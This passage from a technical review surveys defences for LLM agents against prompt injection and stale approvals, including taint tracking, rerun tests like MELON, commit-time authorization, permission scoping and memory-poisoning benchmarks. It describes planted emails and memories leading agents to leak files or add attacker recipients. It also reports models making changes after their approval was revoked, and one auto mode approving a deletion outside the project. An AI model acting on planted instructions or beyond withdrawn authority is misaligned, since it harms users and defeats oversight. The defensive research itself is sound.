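Matching values to sources works when the agent copies something, but it can miss the email's influence in the thank-you case. The email could lead the agent to send the file to someone already in the user's contacts. Every value in the call would then come from a trusted source, even though the email caused the action.

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, separate these two kinds of influence and add a third, in which an agent saves untrusted content in memory and uses it in a later session. Their system, NeuroTaint, builds a graph of everything the agent read, stored and did. For each sensitive action, it compares the wording and meaning of the values in the call with earlier untrusted content, so it can detect paraphrases. If it finds no match, it removes or replaces the suspected content and checks whether the agent would still have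 acted.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own collection of 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real flows from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

That comparison probably understates what labels can do. Cai and colleagues say that FIDES tracks known paths between tools and misses a search result that makes the agent call a different tool. But in the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, any call the model proposes after reading an untrusted page inherits the page's label, whichever tool it uses. FIDES would therefore mark such a call as untrusted, along with many harmless ones. The two systems also do different jobs. NeuroTaint examines a run after it has finished, taking about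 a quarter of a second per step, so it can explain an incident but can't prevent one. It also leaves the user to decide whether a flow was harmful.

A blocked call can also influence what the agent does next. Chinaei points out that an agent may learn something from a refusal, such as the existence of a protected record, and reveal it in a later message. His system therefore links each refused call to the next call. He tested this on only three scenarios, but the risk of such leaks is a good reason for a turn-boundary check to tell the agent as little as possible about why it blocked an action.

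### Rerunning the decision

A program can find a cause that leaves no trace in the call by changing the input and checking whether the decision changes. *AttriGuard* (2026) recommends this approach because an attacker can reword planted text indefinitely, but the text does harm only when the agent acts on it. The obvious test is to remove the email and rerun the decision. If the agent no longer proposes to send the file, the email was a necessary cause.

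MELON, the best-documented of these tests, does the reverse. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, keep the untrusted content and hide the user's request. They reason that an action which serves the user should depend on what the user asked for, so if the agent makes the same call without the request, the untrusted content is probably in control. At each step the program does the following:

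1. It runs the agent normally and notes the proposed tool calls.
2. It runs the agent again with everything the tools have returned, but with a neutral task in place of the user's request.
3. It adds any calls from the second run to a list that it keeps for the rest of the task.
4. It compares the calls from the normal run with that list, and raises an alarm if any two are similar enough.

MELON needs the list because the second run has no user task to finish and may reach the planted task sooner than the first run. It compares only the most important parts of a call, so for an email it checks the recipient but not the text.

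On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.1% to 0.24%. For the most effective kind, the rate fell from 51.0% to 0.95%. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 80% to 68%. The second run roughly doubles the cost of calling the model, but it can happen at the same time as the first, so it adds little delay.

MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real security risks. That concern is fair, but because the user asked the agent to follow the instructions, it ought to escalate rather than simply stop. Of the 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 73% succeeded through the agent's reply to the user, which MELON doesn't examine. Most of the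 others were missed because the agent made different calls in the two runs.

"Provable" in the paper's title refers to a version of the defence that uses many different neutral tasks and averages the results. If *μ* is the average similarity score for harmless actions and *θ* is the alarm threshold, the chance of a false alarm with *n* neutral tasks is at most exp(−2*n*(*θ* − *μ*)²). With *n* = 100, *θ* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.3, this limit is about 0.03% (the paper gives 0.018%, apparently a slip). The formula assumes that the runs make independent errors, which is unlikely when the same model reads the same emails each time. Also, 100 extra runs per step would take far too much computation for an assistant.

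Delayed instructions pose a particular problem for MELON, because they make the action depend on the user's message. If the program hides the word "thanks", the planted condition may not be met. The second run then makes no call, and the comparison suggests that the user's message was responsible. Zhu and colleagues tested only instructions for immediate action, so nobody knows how often this would happen. Removing the untrusted content avoids the problem, but has a weakness of its own. These are the results one would expect from each test:

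| Situation | Rerun without the untrusted content | Rerun without the user's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Thank-you case | Sends nothing | May send nothing, because the condition isn't met |
| Recipient case | Still tries to send the report, but has no address | Sends nothing |
| User asks the agent to do the tasks on an online list | Does no tasks | May do the tasks anyway |

In the recipient case, which is the clearest, the agent makes the same decision without the email but doesn't produce the same address. A program that compares the calls part by part can therefore accept the decision and flag the address. The thank-you case and the online list look the same in the middle column, although one action is an attack and the other is what the user requested.

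*CausalArmor* (2026) measures each passage's influence by removing one passage at a time and recording how much less likely the model becomes to propose the same action. If an untrusted passage has more influence than the user's request, CausalArmor triggers a defence. Testing passages separately is known to be less reliable when they duplicate each other, because if two emails contain the same planted instruction, removing either one changes little. A program can avoid this problem by also removing all the untrusted content at once, which requires another run.

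### Influence is not guilt

Even when tracing correctly shows that an email influenced an action, that alone is little evidence of whether the user authorised it, because people use agents to act on what others send them. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right sequence of calls depends on what the tools return. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, blocking every action influenced by untrusted content would stop nearly all legitimate work.

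*From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes what influences a decision from what supports it. A tool's output can lead an agent to act without giving it a good reason to. In the thank-you case, the email influences the action, but nothing supports it. In the recipient case, the user's request supports sending the report, but the email influences the choice of address without supporting it.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar distinction into a rule. Trusted sources must authorise the operation and its target, while the other values may come from anywhere. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice to account B, the invoice may supply the amount. If the invoice also contains a request to pay account C, the agent should ignore it because the user chose the target.

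The rule handles the thank-you case correctly, since the user has authorised no operation. It would also stop an unverified address in the recipient case, but it is too permissive about amounts. In the disputed refund that Amazon's researchers used as a test, the user authorised a refund to the buyer, and only the inflated sum came from untrusted evidence. An amount needs its own support if a wrong one would do serious harm.

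PROVISO is a trained model that doesn't apply the rule directly. It receives text marked as trusted or external, and learns from past outcomes whether to release an action or choose an alternative. No existing defence beat it on both security and usefulness in four sets of tests. For AgentDojo, however, it could try out the agent's run and a recovery run in a copy of the environment before choosing between them, which isn't possible with a real mail server. A learned decision is also harder for an operator to inspect than a written rule.

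*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) judges content by what its source is entitled to say. In the paper's example, a user asks for noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. A restaurant rated 3.9 claims in its description that the platform has raised its rating to 4.9, and the agent believes this and orders there. A check on the action would find nothing wrong, because the order fits the request and the facts as the agent understands them. But a restaurant has no authority over the platform's ratings, so the claim doesn't belong in its description even if it is true.

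PIPES looks for such claims before the agent reads a tool's result. For structured data, it has a description of what each field should contain and who controls it. For emails and web pages, it infers from the earlier steps why the agent opened them. If the agent opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, an email from anyone else containing new instructions doesn't fit. PIPES removes only the items that fail these checks, so ordinary untrusted content still reaches the agent.

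The researchers, from the chip company NVIDIA, tested PIPES against an attacker who could read the agent's reasoning and revise the planted text after each failure. Over six sets of tasks, PIPES reduced the attacker's average success rate from 84.7% to 2.3%. The agent completed 92.5% of ordinary tasks with PIPES and 90.6% without it. However, the attacker could change only one item in each run. The researchers also wrote field descriptions for tools that lacked them, and an operator would have to do the same for every such tool. The result is still encouraging for the refund case, because a buyer's evidence has no authority over the order record.

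### The agent's own explanation

An agent's explanation of why it wants to act is not reliable evidence of the action's source, although asking for one would be much simpler than tracing the action. The agent writes its explanation from the same context that produced the action, including any planted text. Under the rule for combining labels, an explanation the agent writes after reading an untrusted email is untrusted. Yan and colleagues apply this rule to everything an agent produces after it reads outside content, including its private reasoning. If an email leads the agent to mistakenly conclude that the user has already approved a transfer, the agent may give that approval as its reason.

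In AuthGraph, the model that draws the graph of the run may be misled about where a value came from, so the checker searches the original tool outputs and ignores the model's account of them. A model's account of its sources can also be wrong when no one is interfering with it. In some of the attacks that MELON missed, the agent stated a fact as if it had looked it up, but it had made no tool call to do so.

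An agent's explanation of its action can save time if the program verifies it. The program can require the agent to cite a user message as authorisation, and ordinary code can confirm that the message exists, that the user sent it, and when. A separate check is then needed to determine whether the message covers the action.

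## When does an earlier approval stop applying?

A user's message can be genuine and cover the proposed action, yet no longer authorise it by the time the action takes effect. An agent may read an approval, spend ten minutes preparing the work, and then act without checking the approval again. If the user changed their mind during those ten minutes, a check made at the start would not detect it.

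Programmers know this as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks a fact and then relies on it, but the fact changes in between. For example, a program with wide permissions confirms that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. If somebody redirects the name to another file between the two steps, the program writes to a file it never checked. Checking again just before opening the file only shortens the gap. The usual remedy is to make the check and the action atomic, which means that nothing can change between them.

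Agents leave much longer gaps between a check and the action that relies on it than ordinary programs do, because they plan and wait for tools and people. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made the first dedicated study of the flaw in LLM agents, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). That review also describes later work that found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. In one of Lilienthal and Hong's countermeasures, a model rewrites the user's request so that the agent checks the current state immediately before acting. This helps if the agent follows the rewritten request, but the state can still change after that check.

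### Four ways an approval can fail

Suppose the user has approved sending version 7 of the October report to Dana at her work address. That approval can stop applying in four ways.

| Failure | Example | What the check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The user withdrew it | The user says "hold off" while the message is waiting to go out | Whether the approval is still live |
| Its facts changed | A colleague adds salary figures to the report | Which version the user approved |
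| It covered a different effect | The agent sends the report to Dana's whole team | The exact file, recipient and operation |
| The agent already used it | The mail service responds slowly, so the agent sends the report again | Whether the approval has any uses left |

Withdrawing an approval only works if it happens before the action takes effect. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that recipients may already have stored the data by the time a user revokes consent.

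Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, looked for these failures in public security advisories and found 17, all since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent OpenClaw. In 12 of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the approval screen had left out, or running it on a different machine. In the other five, the product still treated the approval as valid after a change that should have ended it. In one case somebody could rewrite a script after the user had approved it, and in another the operator tightened its policy while an approved action was still in a queue.

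With only 17 advisories, 13 of them about OpenClaw, the sample doesn't show how common either failure is. Expiry dates are still not enough. A time limit would not have prevented the 12 coverage failures, because those approvals covered the wrong effect from the moment the user gave them.

Two widely used agent frameworks make both kinds possible. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature matches the user's approvals to the waiting calls by their position in a list, and that OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval policy or the state of the outside world when the tool runs.

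### Checking at the moment the action takes effect

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. "Commit" is the database term for the moment a change becomes permanent, and here it means the last point at which the system can still hold the action back. At that moment, the service that carries out the action must have at least one justification with five parts:

- a grant, which is a live approval that names the exact effect
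- current premises, the outside facts that the approval depends on, such as the version of the report
- completed dependencies, meaning any steps that had to finish first, such as a second person's review
- a binding, which shows that the request the service is about to carry out is the one that the grant names
- an eligible path, meaning that nobody has cancelled or replaced the branch of work that produced the request.

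For a justification *J* and an exact effect *c*, the core of the test is:

valid(*J*, *c*) = live(grant, *c*) AND current(premises) AND ready(dependencies) AND matches(binding, *c*) AND eligible(path)

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and the developer decides whether an action also needs the other three requirements. The service may act if at least one justification passes every check. For example, if two managers have each approved a change and one withdraws their approval, the other's approval is still enough.

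The five parts must all belong to the same justification. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an approver gives approval 3 for a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the approver gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it, while approval 3 stays live. A service that checks each part separately will find a live approval from approval 3 and a current version from approval 4, so it will make the change even though no live approval covers version 8. To prevent this, each piece of evidence carries the identifier of its justification, and the service rejects any set whose identifiers differ.

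The agent can pass these identifiers along but can't write the evidence. The system responsible for each fact supplies the evidence and digitally signs it. The approval service does this for the grant, and the file store does it for the version. An agent that has wrongly concluded from an email that the user approved a transfer therefore has no evidence of approval to present. In the thank-you case, there is no grant for sending the private file, so the mail service would refuse the request regardless of what the agent had concluded.

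The recipient case shows why the timing matters. Suppose the user has confirmed Dana's address.

1. At 10:00 the user approves sending version 7 of the report to that address. The approval service records a grant.
2. At 10:01 the agent prepares the message, and an early check finds all five parts in order.
3. At 10:02 the user cancels the approval from their phone. The report, the address and the prepared message stay exactly as they were.
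4. At 10:03 the agent hands the message to the mail service. If the service checks only that the report is still at version 7, it sends the message. If it checks the grant in the same step as sending, it refuses.

The early check was correct when it ran, and it is still useful because it rejects requests that have no chance of approval with little computation. But only the check at 10:03 can reflect what happened at 10:02. An ordinary mail server has no such check, so a developer would have to put a gateway in front of it and make sure the agent has no other way to send mail.

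### A grant that expires and works once

The check at 10:03 is easy to make atomic if one database holds both the approvals and the resource the agent wants to change. Often two services hold them, and the service that makes the change can't lock the other's records while it does so. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service confirms that the approval is valid and then issues a reservation. This second, temporary grant names the exact effect and the version of the resource, and it contains an expiry time and a single-use number. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same step and refuses it if the agent presents it again.

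A reservation creates a short period in which withdrawing approval may have no effect. If the reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each service's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the action can happen no later than *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. For a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 10.002 seconds.

The single-use number protects only the reservation. If the user's original approval is still valid, the agent could ask for another reservation and send the report twice. A developer who wants one approval to permit only one action has to declare the original approval single-use as well.

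A reservation with a very short lifetime can expire before it is used. When sixteen workers shared one client program on a desktop computer, almost every reservation with a 100-millisecond lifetime expired, because requests typically waited about a third of a second inside the program. With a ten-second lifetime, all the requests completed if each changed a different record. A longer lifetime doesn't help when workers try to change the same record. When all sixteen tried, only one succeeded, because its change created a new version of the record and the other fifteen reservations weren't for that version.

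### What agents do when an approval changes

A simpler approach is to tell the agent the rule and trust it to notice changes. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval, and the conditions under which it was given, still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered a condition. The agent got no signal in some runs, a factual notice in others, and a tool for looking up the current status in others. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent finishing the task by making a change it no longer had authority to make.

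| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests, which makes its results harder to compare.

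The column without a signal overstates the failures, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent could not discover the change, so any completed task counted as unauthorised. In the other 14, the agent could have seen the change with its ordinary reading tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol because the model used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in only 12.

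Notices worked well for the three strongest models, so a program that learns of a withdrawal should tell the agent. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures in that column happened because it sent the final request together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. A better model might avoid that mistake, but no model can react to a withdrawal that comes after its last step.

Ordinary benchmarks don't detect these failures. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the five models made 13 changes just after the experiment revoked their authority. The official scoring gave full credit for all 13 because it checks only whether the final database is correct.

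### What protected services stopped

When the service itself checked for a complete justification, it blocked every unauthorised change. This proves little on its own, because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. The comparisons with weaker checks are more informative. In one set of 300 requests, Santos-Grueiro had the approval and the ticket on separate services. A client that reread both services just before acting caught approvals that had already been withdrawn, but missed every withdrawal made after it reread them. The reservation caught both kinds of withdrawal. This is direct evidence that confirming the state immediately before acting, as Lilienthal and Hong suggested, only partly solves the problem.

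In the LangChain tests, five models attempted 131 changes to tickets. The protected service made all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. In one scenario, all five models grouped two changes that a person had approved for the same version of a ticket. The first change created a new version, which made the second approval out of date even though nobody outside the conversation had done anything. LangChain on its own always made the second change, while the protected version always refused it. A user might well have wanted both changes, so some of these refusals would annoy people.

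An agent can still finish its task after a refusal. In another test, agents fixed a software bug and then had to publish the fix, with instructions to use a separately approved test site if they lost permission for the live one. The researchers revoked that permission without telling the agents. When the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to the live site in all 12 runs. When it also checked whether they still had permission, they published to the test site in 11 runs and stopped in one.

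The method adds an average of less than a millisecond to a process that takes about 50 milliseconds. The greater difficulty is deciding which facts each approval depends on. If the developer leaves one out, the service won't detect a change to it, and if the developer includes irrelevant ones, the service refuses valid requests. In one set of tests, approvals tied to a counter for the whole service failed in all nine harmless cases, while approvals tied only to the relevant facts passed in all nine.

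Commit-time authorization also starts from a recorded grant and assumes that the approval service issued it honestly. It doesn't determine whether "yes" approved the transfer or whether "hold off" withdrew that approval. Something else has to turn the conversation into grants and withdrawals, and if a model does that, the authorization check won't catch its mistakes. A confirmation screen avoids this problem for approvals, because ordinary code can write the grant from the action on the screen. Withdrawals are harder because users mostly make them in passing. When a message might be a withdrawal, it is safer to suspend the grant and ask, because if the suspension is wrong, the user only has to answer one extra question.

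### Stored permissions

Many agents let a user answer a permission prompt with "always allow". This grant has no end date and usually covers a whole tool. It can undo the protection in the thank-you case. The user's "thanks" still authorises nothing, but if the user once chose "always allow" for sending email, the program already has a live grant, so it doesn't ask. Such a permission can support commit-time authorization only if the approval service recorded its scope and derives a separate grant from it for each exact action.

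Users often save permissions without meaning to make a lasting decision. Of the 16 people in Li's user study of permission prompts, 13 said they chose "always allow" just to dismiss prompts. For a similar reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A user who approves the same request ten times may trust it or may have stopped reading, and a program can't distinguish the two from the approvals alone.

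Stored permissions are often hard to revoke. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, two of them only between sessions. Commercial products generally did better, but when they tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but reopened sessions kept it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that run for long periods, found many ways to grant and check permission but almost none to revoke it or let it expire.

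Residual authority is permission that outlasts the circumstances in which the user gave it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that it raised the success rate of attacks on agents by up to 35.1 percentage points.

### Narrower permissions

One response is to limit what the user permits by choosing "always." Li and six co-authors built Conleash, a system that sits between an agent and its tools and offers the user narrower or broader permissions. When an agent wants to email a financial report, the options specify which files it may attach and who may receive them. If the agent later tries to send another file to somebody else, Conleash prompts the user again.

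Conleash describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. A stored permission covers a new call only if it is at least as wide on all four:

covered = source within limit AND destination within limit AND sensitivity within limit AND effects within limit

Permission to read files in a project's sales folder therefore covers another file in that folder, but not the user's home directory or deleting anything. The user can also set rules that no later permission overrides, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. Conleash tracks sensitive data as the agent transforms it, so that rule still applies if the agent compresses a file before attaching it. An LLM sorts each call into these categories, and a logic program then determines whether to allow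 it, block it or ask the user.

The researchers tested Conleash on 984 LLM-generated sequences of tool calls, which they had reviewed. It allowed 98.3% of the calls that stayed within earlier permissions and caught 99.4% of those that should have led to a question or a block. They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 calls in those sessions, 291 went beyond what the user had previously allowed. Conleash caught 278 of these (95.5%), Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and permissions for a whole tool caught none.

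The comparison makes auto mode look worse than it is. Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous in itself, but the researchers labeled the 291 calls using Conleash's own definition of a boundary. The user may have been happy to allow some of those calls. The difference in criteria still matters, because in one session an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode approved this as a routine operation on local files.

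In the user study, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Conleash allowed 41.9% of calls automatically because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred Conleash. This suggests that people will accept lasting permissions more readily when they can see the limits, although a study this small can't show how they would behave after months of use. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 81.3% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions were also more willing to grant access with clear bounds, and 22.4% refused blanket permission altogether.

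Conleash has two drawbacks for a check that runs during a conversation. The LLM took 4.69 seconds to sort a call into categories, although the decision took 8.2 milliseconds and the researchers expect to do most of the sorting in advance. Conleash also cannot express a time limit such as "allow for today", so its permissions, though narrow in scope, last until somebody removes them.

### How long an approval should last

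*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was once valid but becomes stale or excessive as the work goes on. Every time limit on an approval has a drawback. A long limit lets the agent act on authority that the user may have forgotten giving, while a short one makes the system ask so often that users tire of the prompts and choose a broad "remember my approval", which leaves them with the stale consent that the prompts were supposed to prevent.

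This trade-off applies to the user's approval but not to the temporary grants that programs exchange. An approval service can issue a ten-second reservation from a month-old approval without involving the user, so frequent automatic checks add no prompts as long as nothing relevant has changed. A developer can keep the reservations very short and let the user's approval last until something ends it, such as a withdrawal, the end of the task, a change in one of its premises or its last permitted use.

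For stored permissions, Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend recording the relevant circumstances with each permission, comparing them with the present ones before each use, and showing the user what has changed if the program needs to ask again. Limiting each approval to the task in which the user gave it would stop old approvals from carrying over, but the user would have to approve the same routine action again in every new task. Nobody has yet worked out which circumstances to record for every kind of tool. Until then, a cautious developer can reserve lasting permissions for narrow actions that the user can undo, and require a new approval for each payment, deletion or message to an outsider that the user hasn't just requested.

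## What if the instruction and the action are in different sessions or agents?

A source label protects the user only while it stays attached to the text. Agents constantly rewrite what they have read when they shorten long conversations, save notes for later sessions (a session is one conversation), write instructions for their own reuse, and hand tasks to other agents. Each step can keep an email's content but lose the record that it came from an email.

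### Where the label disappears

When a conversation fills the context window, the program has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested how nine coding agents do this. Five first merge the conversation into one plain text, which destroys the reliable record of who wrote what. In those five, text planted in a file or web page entered the summary as the user's instruction in 87% to 100% of trials. The other four keep each message's author in a separate field, and their summaries never presented the planted text as the user's instruction. They often kept the text but attributed it to a document.

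Dabirsiaghi works for Pixee. Most of the trials ran the agents' summarising prompts on staged conversations instead of running the full products. A rule in the prompt against following planted instructions stopped only 13% to 25% of the false attributions. Ordinary code that compared everything the summary attributed to the user with the user's real messages, which the program still held, caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. Recording who wrote each message in a separate field prevents the problem.

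Saved memories can lose the source even when the program has kept it until then. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe how a model that condenses a session into memories can turn outside content into apparent user history. In the thank-you case, this would happen as follows:

1. In the first session, the agent summarises the email. The program labels both the email and the summary as untrusted.
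2. After the session, a model writes notes for future use. One note says that the user wants the private file sent out when a job is finished. The memory store saves the sentence without its label.
3. A week later, the user starts a new session. The context contains nothing untrusted, and the program loads the note as part of the user's history.
4. The user thanks the agent for some other task, and the agent proposes to send the file.

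The label disappears in step 2, although nobody decided to trust the email. A provenance check in step 4 would find only a user message and a note about the user. Unless it accepted the note as a standing instruction, a check for a recent, explicit instruction would still block the call because "thanks" is not a request.

Xu and colleagues had six small open models write memories without telling them to keep track of sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, at least 96% of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's history or an established procedure. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that commercial memory products turn a hedged remark into a confident statement of fact and drop its source, and that agents then act on the confident version.

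Xu and colleagues propose extending the rule for combining integrity labels to memory, so that no claim in a memory has more authority than its least trusted source. The program stores the label in a field that the model writing the memory can't edit, so writing "user-confirmed" in a note doesn't raise its authority. Only a recorded confirmation by the user can raise a claim's authority, and only for a particular target, kind of risk and scope. Before a tool call runs, code matches its values to the memories they came from. Outside content is enough for reading, but purchases, messages and password changes need a confirmed source. The check blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in the tests, as expected, because the tests supplied it with correct labels.

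Labels also help with repairing a poisoned memory store. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to do this and found that deleting every entry with an untrusted source worked best. That method scored 0.64 on the paper's measure of recovery, while detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise legitimate, trusted memory without also destroying the useful part, so those entries had to go to a person.

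### Storing an instruction and acting on it

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, measured separately whether an agent saves a planted instruction and whether it later obeys it. The experiment has four sessions. In the first, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save them, and the document store contains a planted rule to send copies of emails to an attacker. Two unrelated sessions follow. In the fourth, the user asks the agent to review its saved policies and draft a project update. Between sessions, the program wipes the conversation but keeps the memory and the document store. The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the attacker's address.

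Leong tried six defences on nine open models in 5,040 runs, including harmless controls. Leong chose these models because they save the rule. The results from two of them couldn't be reproduced later, so the table covers the other seven.

| Defence | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6% |
| Filtering the user's message (two methods) | 100% |
| Screening retrieved documents with a small classifier or a small LLM | 100% |
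| Adding security rules to the agent's prompt | 100% |
| Removing the tool that reads saved memories | 0% |

The filters on the user's message failed because the planted rule was never in that message. The two document screens received the rule but didn't flag it. Three much stronger models, tested separately, each flagged the same document all 50 times it was presented and raised no false alarms on harmless documents, although a single document is weak evidence.

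Removing the memory tool also removes the benefit of memory, and it doesn't always work. Three other models, hosted by Amazon, still sent the email in 33% to 98% of runs because they found the rule again in the document store. Clearing a poisoned memory is therefore not enough if the agent can still reach the original document.

Warning the model about a memory's source may not help either. In another test, the program put a notice before each recalled memory saying that nobody had validated it. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1 both still sent the email in all 50 runs. Code that deleted any address missing from the user's current message stopped the attack in the three models for which Leong could interpret the results. An attacker could disguise an address to get past this simple filter, but the results suggest that a program should enforce labels itself instead of showing them to the model.

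Leong also ran the attack, without defences, on 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven sent the email in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven did so in some runs. These figures replace earlier ones, which were too low because a bug made the memory tool discard the planted rule. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't save the rule. When Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 saved the attacker's address, they always put it inside a security warning.

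GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually saved the attacker's address but never emailed it in 40 runs each. This didn't show that they had resisted the attack, because the request asked only for a draft and they sent almost no email to anyone. When Leong supplied the content of the update and asked the agent to send it to the team, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 and Haiku in 6.

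In this follow-up, the user asked for an email and the agent added one recipient, so a turn-boundary check would have to test each recipient, as in the recipient case.

### Conversations, memories and skills compared

Some agents also keep skills, which are written procedures for a kind of task or a particular tool. An agent that updates a skill after reading a web page can store the page's content as its own working method. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, compared skills with memories and conversation history. They call it a Sleeper Attack when content planted during one request causes harm during a later one.

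The benchmark has 1,896 cases, including versions in which the harm can only happen during the first request. Most of the tools are simulated, and fixed rules determine whether the agent took the harmful action with the harmful values. The table gives average success rates over seven models.

| What the attacker plants | Same request | Later, from conversation | Later, from memory | Later, from a skill |
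|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that needs details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

False facts were the most effective, probably because the agent doesn't have to accept a new goal. In one case, the user asks the agent to remove a discontinued product from a shop, and the agent deletes a different product because the attacker supplied the identifier. The user did request a deletion, so only a check on the identifier would catch the error.

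The middle row is a variant of the yes case. A user asks for nearby coffee shops, and the agent asks for the name of a private code repository and a collaborator. When the user answers, the agent gives the collaborator access to the repository and then lists the coffee shops. Both details came from the user and were accurate, but supplying a detail doesn't authorise whatever the agent does with it. A check that only confirmed where each value came from would approve the call that grants access.

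An attack that fails once can succeed later. When Qwen3.5-Plus saved a planted instruction to memory, 41.0% of the attacks succeeded at the first opportunity. The total reached 85.6% after the researchers gave the failed attacks another chance in a new session. Distance offers little protection in skills. In a test with up to 20 requests, the success rate for false facts fell from 62.7% to 40.7% in conversation history but only from 68.5% to 63.1% in skills.

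Li and colleagues tested three defences on four of the models. With no defence, 31.8% of attacks succeeded. Adding reliability instructions to the prompt reduced this to 21.4%, and having a safety model mark harmful tool results as untrusted reduced it to 19.8%. The best defence also screened each proposed change to a memory or skill and blocked unsafe ones, which reduced it to 16.4%. None of the three independently checked the final action before it was taken. They also reproduced the attacks in OpenCode, a real coding agent with working file, database and web tools, where about 40% succeeded against each of two models.

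### Keeping typed values apart

In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose a memory that keeps what the user typed separate from everything the agent found. Like FIDES, PerMIT divides the work between a planner and a quarantined reader without tools. Tool outputs, pasted text and the reader's summaries all enter memory as untrusted, and the planner receives only references to them. Treating pasted text as untrusted avoids the problem it causes for ToolFence and IntentFlow, provided the program can tell pasting from typing.

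If a call needs an untrusted value, the program pauses and shows the user the exact value, its source, the tool and the user's original request. If the user accepts, the program saves a copy that counts as confirmed for that tool, while the original stays untrusted.

In the researchers' example, the agent searches the web for a user's dentist, and one result contains a planted instruction. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's phone number to their sister. The sister's address needs no confirmation because the user has just typed it. The phone number comes from untrusted memory, so the user sees it before the email goes out. If the reader has fetched the planted text instead of the number, the user sees that text and can reject it. In the thank-you case, the planted text would stay hidden from the planner, as it can with FIDES.

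Jiang and colleagues prove two properties for the single-user version, and they have checked the core of both proofs with the proof-checking software Lean 4. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed, character for character, or something the user confirmed for that tool. The second concerns two runs with the same starting point, user input and random choices, but different untrusted content:

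if display(run 1) = display(run 2), then behaviour(run 1) = behaviour(run 2)

"Display" means everything the program showed for review, plus the decisions made. Untrusted content can therefore affect the agent only through something a reviewer could have seen. The proofs assume correct labels and an accurate display, and they don't establish that the reviewer decides well.

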